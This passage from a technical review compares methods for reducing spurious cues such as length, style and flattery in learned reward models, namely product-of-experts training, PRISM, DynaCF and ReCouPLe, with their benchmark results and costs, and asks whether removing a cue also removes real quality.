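Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the method to length bias in language models. Their formula, Softmax(log r₁ + log r₂), combines the outputs of a main model with 7 billion parameters and a bias expert with 560 million. They added random noise to the bias expert's input to obscure the meaning, and trained it at a higher learning rate so that it would pick up simple patterns. They did not give it the length directly.

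After training, Shen and colleagues discarded the bias expert and trained a policy on the main model's scores. On 4,000 sample answers, those scores were more even across lengths than a standard reward model's, and they report better policies. The method adds little computation because the bias expert is small and only needed while training the reward model. But a small model with noisy input may still detect some real quality, and the main model would then learn less about it.

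Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports a related test on SNLI. Despite the title, the method gives each example less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is. Accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. This is weak evidence, because a model that was always right would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as the latter is correct, and the paper gives two different figures for that accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%.

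### Penalising correlation with named cues

PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, measures several cues for each answer and discourages the reward model from using them. A program calculates length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery and creativity from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair with score difference m is

−ln σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂C, where σ is the sigmoid function.

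K measures how similar the two answers are in these cues, from near 0 for very different answers to 1 for identical ones. It makes the model learn slightly more from pairs whose cues match. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each cue, calculated over a batch of answers. Both λ₁ and λ₂ were at most 0.1, so the effect of K is small. For a pair with m = 1, it raises the push on the score difference from 0.27 to at most 0.29. Most of the method's effect may therefore come from the correlation penalty.

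On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model and 87.0% for the best rival method, both of the same size. Policies trained with PRISM had higher win rates than those trained with a standard reward model or with *RRM*. The main drawback is that GPT-4o has to rate the training answers.

Ye and colleagues also found that PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench. But its accuracy was 90.6% on the easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and 46.9% on the hard pairs, where the incorrect answer does. Style therefore still strongly influenced the model, so a near-zero correlation across a whole collection of answers does not show that a cue has stopped affecting individual comparisons.

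### Measuring a reward model's sensitivity during training

DynaCF, the method of Liu and colleagues, tests the reward model on edited answers while it is still learning. Fixed rules remove headings and bullet points from the preferred answer, cut repetition or make its tone more neutral. Edits to mathematical solutions and code must keep every number. The method then compares the score difference for each pair before and after the edit. The sensitivity s is the average change, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference, and the pair's weight in training is

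w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

For example, suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2. If removing the preferred answer's headings lowers its score to 1.5, the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3. The sensitivity is 0.5, and the pair gets half its usual weight.

On RM-Bench's hard pairs, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4B model, which is still no better than guessing, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8B model. Accuracy on the easy pairs barely changed. By the earlier odds calculation, an elaborate style changed the odds by a factor of about four before the repair and about three after it. Training took 12 to 13% more computation.

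When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below that of the unrepaired model. Sensitivities calculated before a reward model has learned a shortcut cannot identify the pairs that encourage it. Training on the edited answers as additional preference pairs did slightly worse than using them only to set the weights. The edits may sometimes remove useful content, and the method does not edit the rejected answers, which may also contain spurious cues.

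### Using stated reasons

ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, adds a short written reason to a preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector φ, and the reward is the inner product φ·θ. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

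φ∥ = ((φ·ψ)/(ψ·ψ)) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Suppose the first coordinate represents size and the second colour, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1). The preferred trajectory A has φ = (3, 2), and trajectory B has φ = (1, 5). Their total rewards are 5 and 6, so the model wrongly ranks B higher. The part of the reward along the reason is 3 for A and 1 for B, which is the right order. Training makes this part account for the preference. The strict version of the method also penalises the squared difference between the remainders, here (2 − 5)² = 9. A looser version only requires the part along the reason to differ more than the remainder. Both versions also limit the share of the reward that the reason can account for.

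In the cube-picking task, the standard model's accuracy after the colour swap was 54%. The strict version reached 82% when trained on two tasks, and 78% when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons. With images as input, accuracy on cube picking rose from 17% for a standard single-task model to 96% with four training tasks.

Part of that gain came from training on several tasks. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, so colour did not consistently indicate size across the full dataset. A standard model trained on all four tasks without reasons reached 53%. The shared reason helped the model recognise what the tasks had in common.

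The researchers used the learned rewards to train policies from recorded trajectories. In simulated tests with the colours swapped, these policies succeeded more often than those trained on the baselines' rewards. The reasons for the preferences were generated automatically from the known true reward, and reasons given by people may be less reliable or more expensive. For the cubes, one sentence explained every preference. A designer could write such a sentence just as easily for a noise ranking, but would have to know which feature should determine the reward.

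### Where these methods have been tested

| Method | Test data | Policy trained with the repaired reward? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RRM* | Text | Yes | About 3.4 times as many training examples |
| Product of experts (Shen and colleagues) | Text | Yes | A second, smaller model during training |
| PRISM | Text | Yes | GPT-4o ratings of answers |
| DynaCF | Text | No | Edited answers, 12–13% more computation |
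| IMPEC | Grid-world trajectories | Yes | Comparisons chosen during training |
| ReCouPLe | Simulated robot trajectories | Yes | Written reasons |

None of these experiments ranked trajectories by noise level or elapsed time, or text by model size. Both methods tested on trajectories rely on information about quality that such rankings do not contain.

### Does removing a cue also remove quality?

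A cue such as length may correlate with quality for good reason, as in Hopper, where the agent earns a bonus for each step it stays upright. Forcing the reward to be uncorrelated with such a cue can therefore make the reward worse.

Suppose length L has a correlation of ρ with the true reward q, and both are scaled to have a variance of 1. Subtracting ρL from q removes the correlation with length. The result has a correlation of √(1 − ρ²) with the true reward, which is 0.87 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.44 when ρ = 0.9. It also penalises the longer of two equally good answers. A method can easily remove part of the true reward in this way. PRISM, for example, penalises the reward's correlation with a set of features that includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness.

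Product-of-experts training can overcorrect in the same way. If a fixed bias expert adds b to the combined score difference and the labels follow quality, the main model fits best when its own score difference equals the correct difference minus b. Discarding the bias expert then leaves a reward that penalises length. If both models are trained together, as in Shen and colleagues' version, the loss depends only on the sum of their scores. The split between the models then depends on their sizes, inputs and learning rates, so the two-feature problem recurs.

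One response is to require only that the reward stay the same when length changes and quality does not. The reward can then still correlate with length. Methods that use ties or edited answers aim for this weaker condition. They do not distort how the reward measures quality if the two versions are equally good, and checking that takes judgement about the task. ReCouPLe's looser version similarly lets features outside the stated reason affect the reward. In a task where several reasons could explain a preference, it ordered 79% of pairs correctly when the researchers changed background colours, compared with 71% for the strict version.

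Another approach is to separate the cue from the rest of the reward and then restore part of it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), which combines models to counter known biases in language tasks, points out that a model cannot ignore the biased features entirely because the task depends on them. *CoLD* (2025) describes Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which splits the reward into a length part and a quality part, then recombines them according to the query. Length could then count for more when a query asks for a detailed explanation than when it asks for a single fact. The method still requires a judgment about how much length each query calls for.

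Policy results show that the objection sometimes applies. *RRM* also tests ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality in the reward. Before correcting for length, ODIN's policy beat GPT-4 in 37.1% of comparisons, while the policy trained on an ordinary reward model won 41.1%. After the correction, ODIN's policy won 48.3% and the ordinary policy 33.5%. Either ODIN removed some useful content along with the length, or the judge favoured long answers, and we can't tell which from the win rates alone. *RRM*'s own policy won 43.3% before the correction and beat GPT-4 more often than the ordinary policy both before and after it, although its answers were almost 30% shorter than the ordinary policy's.
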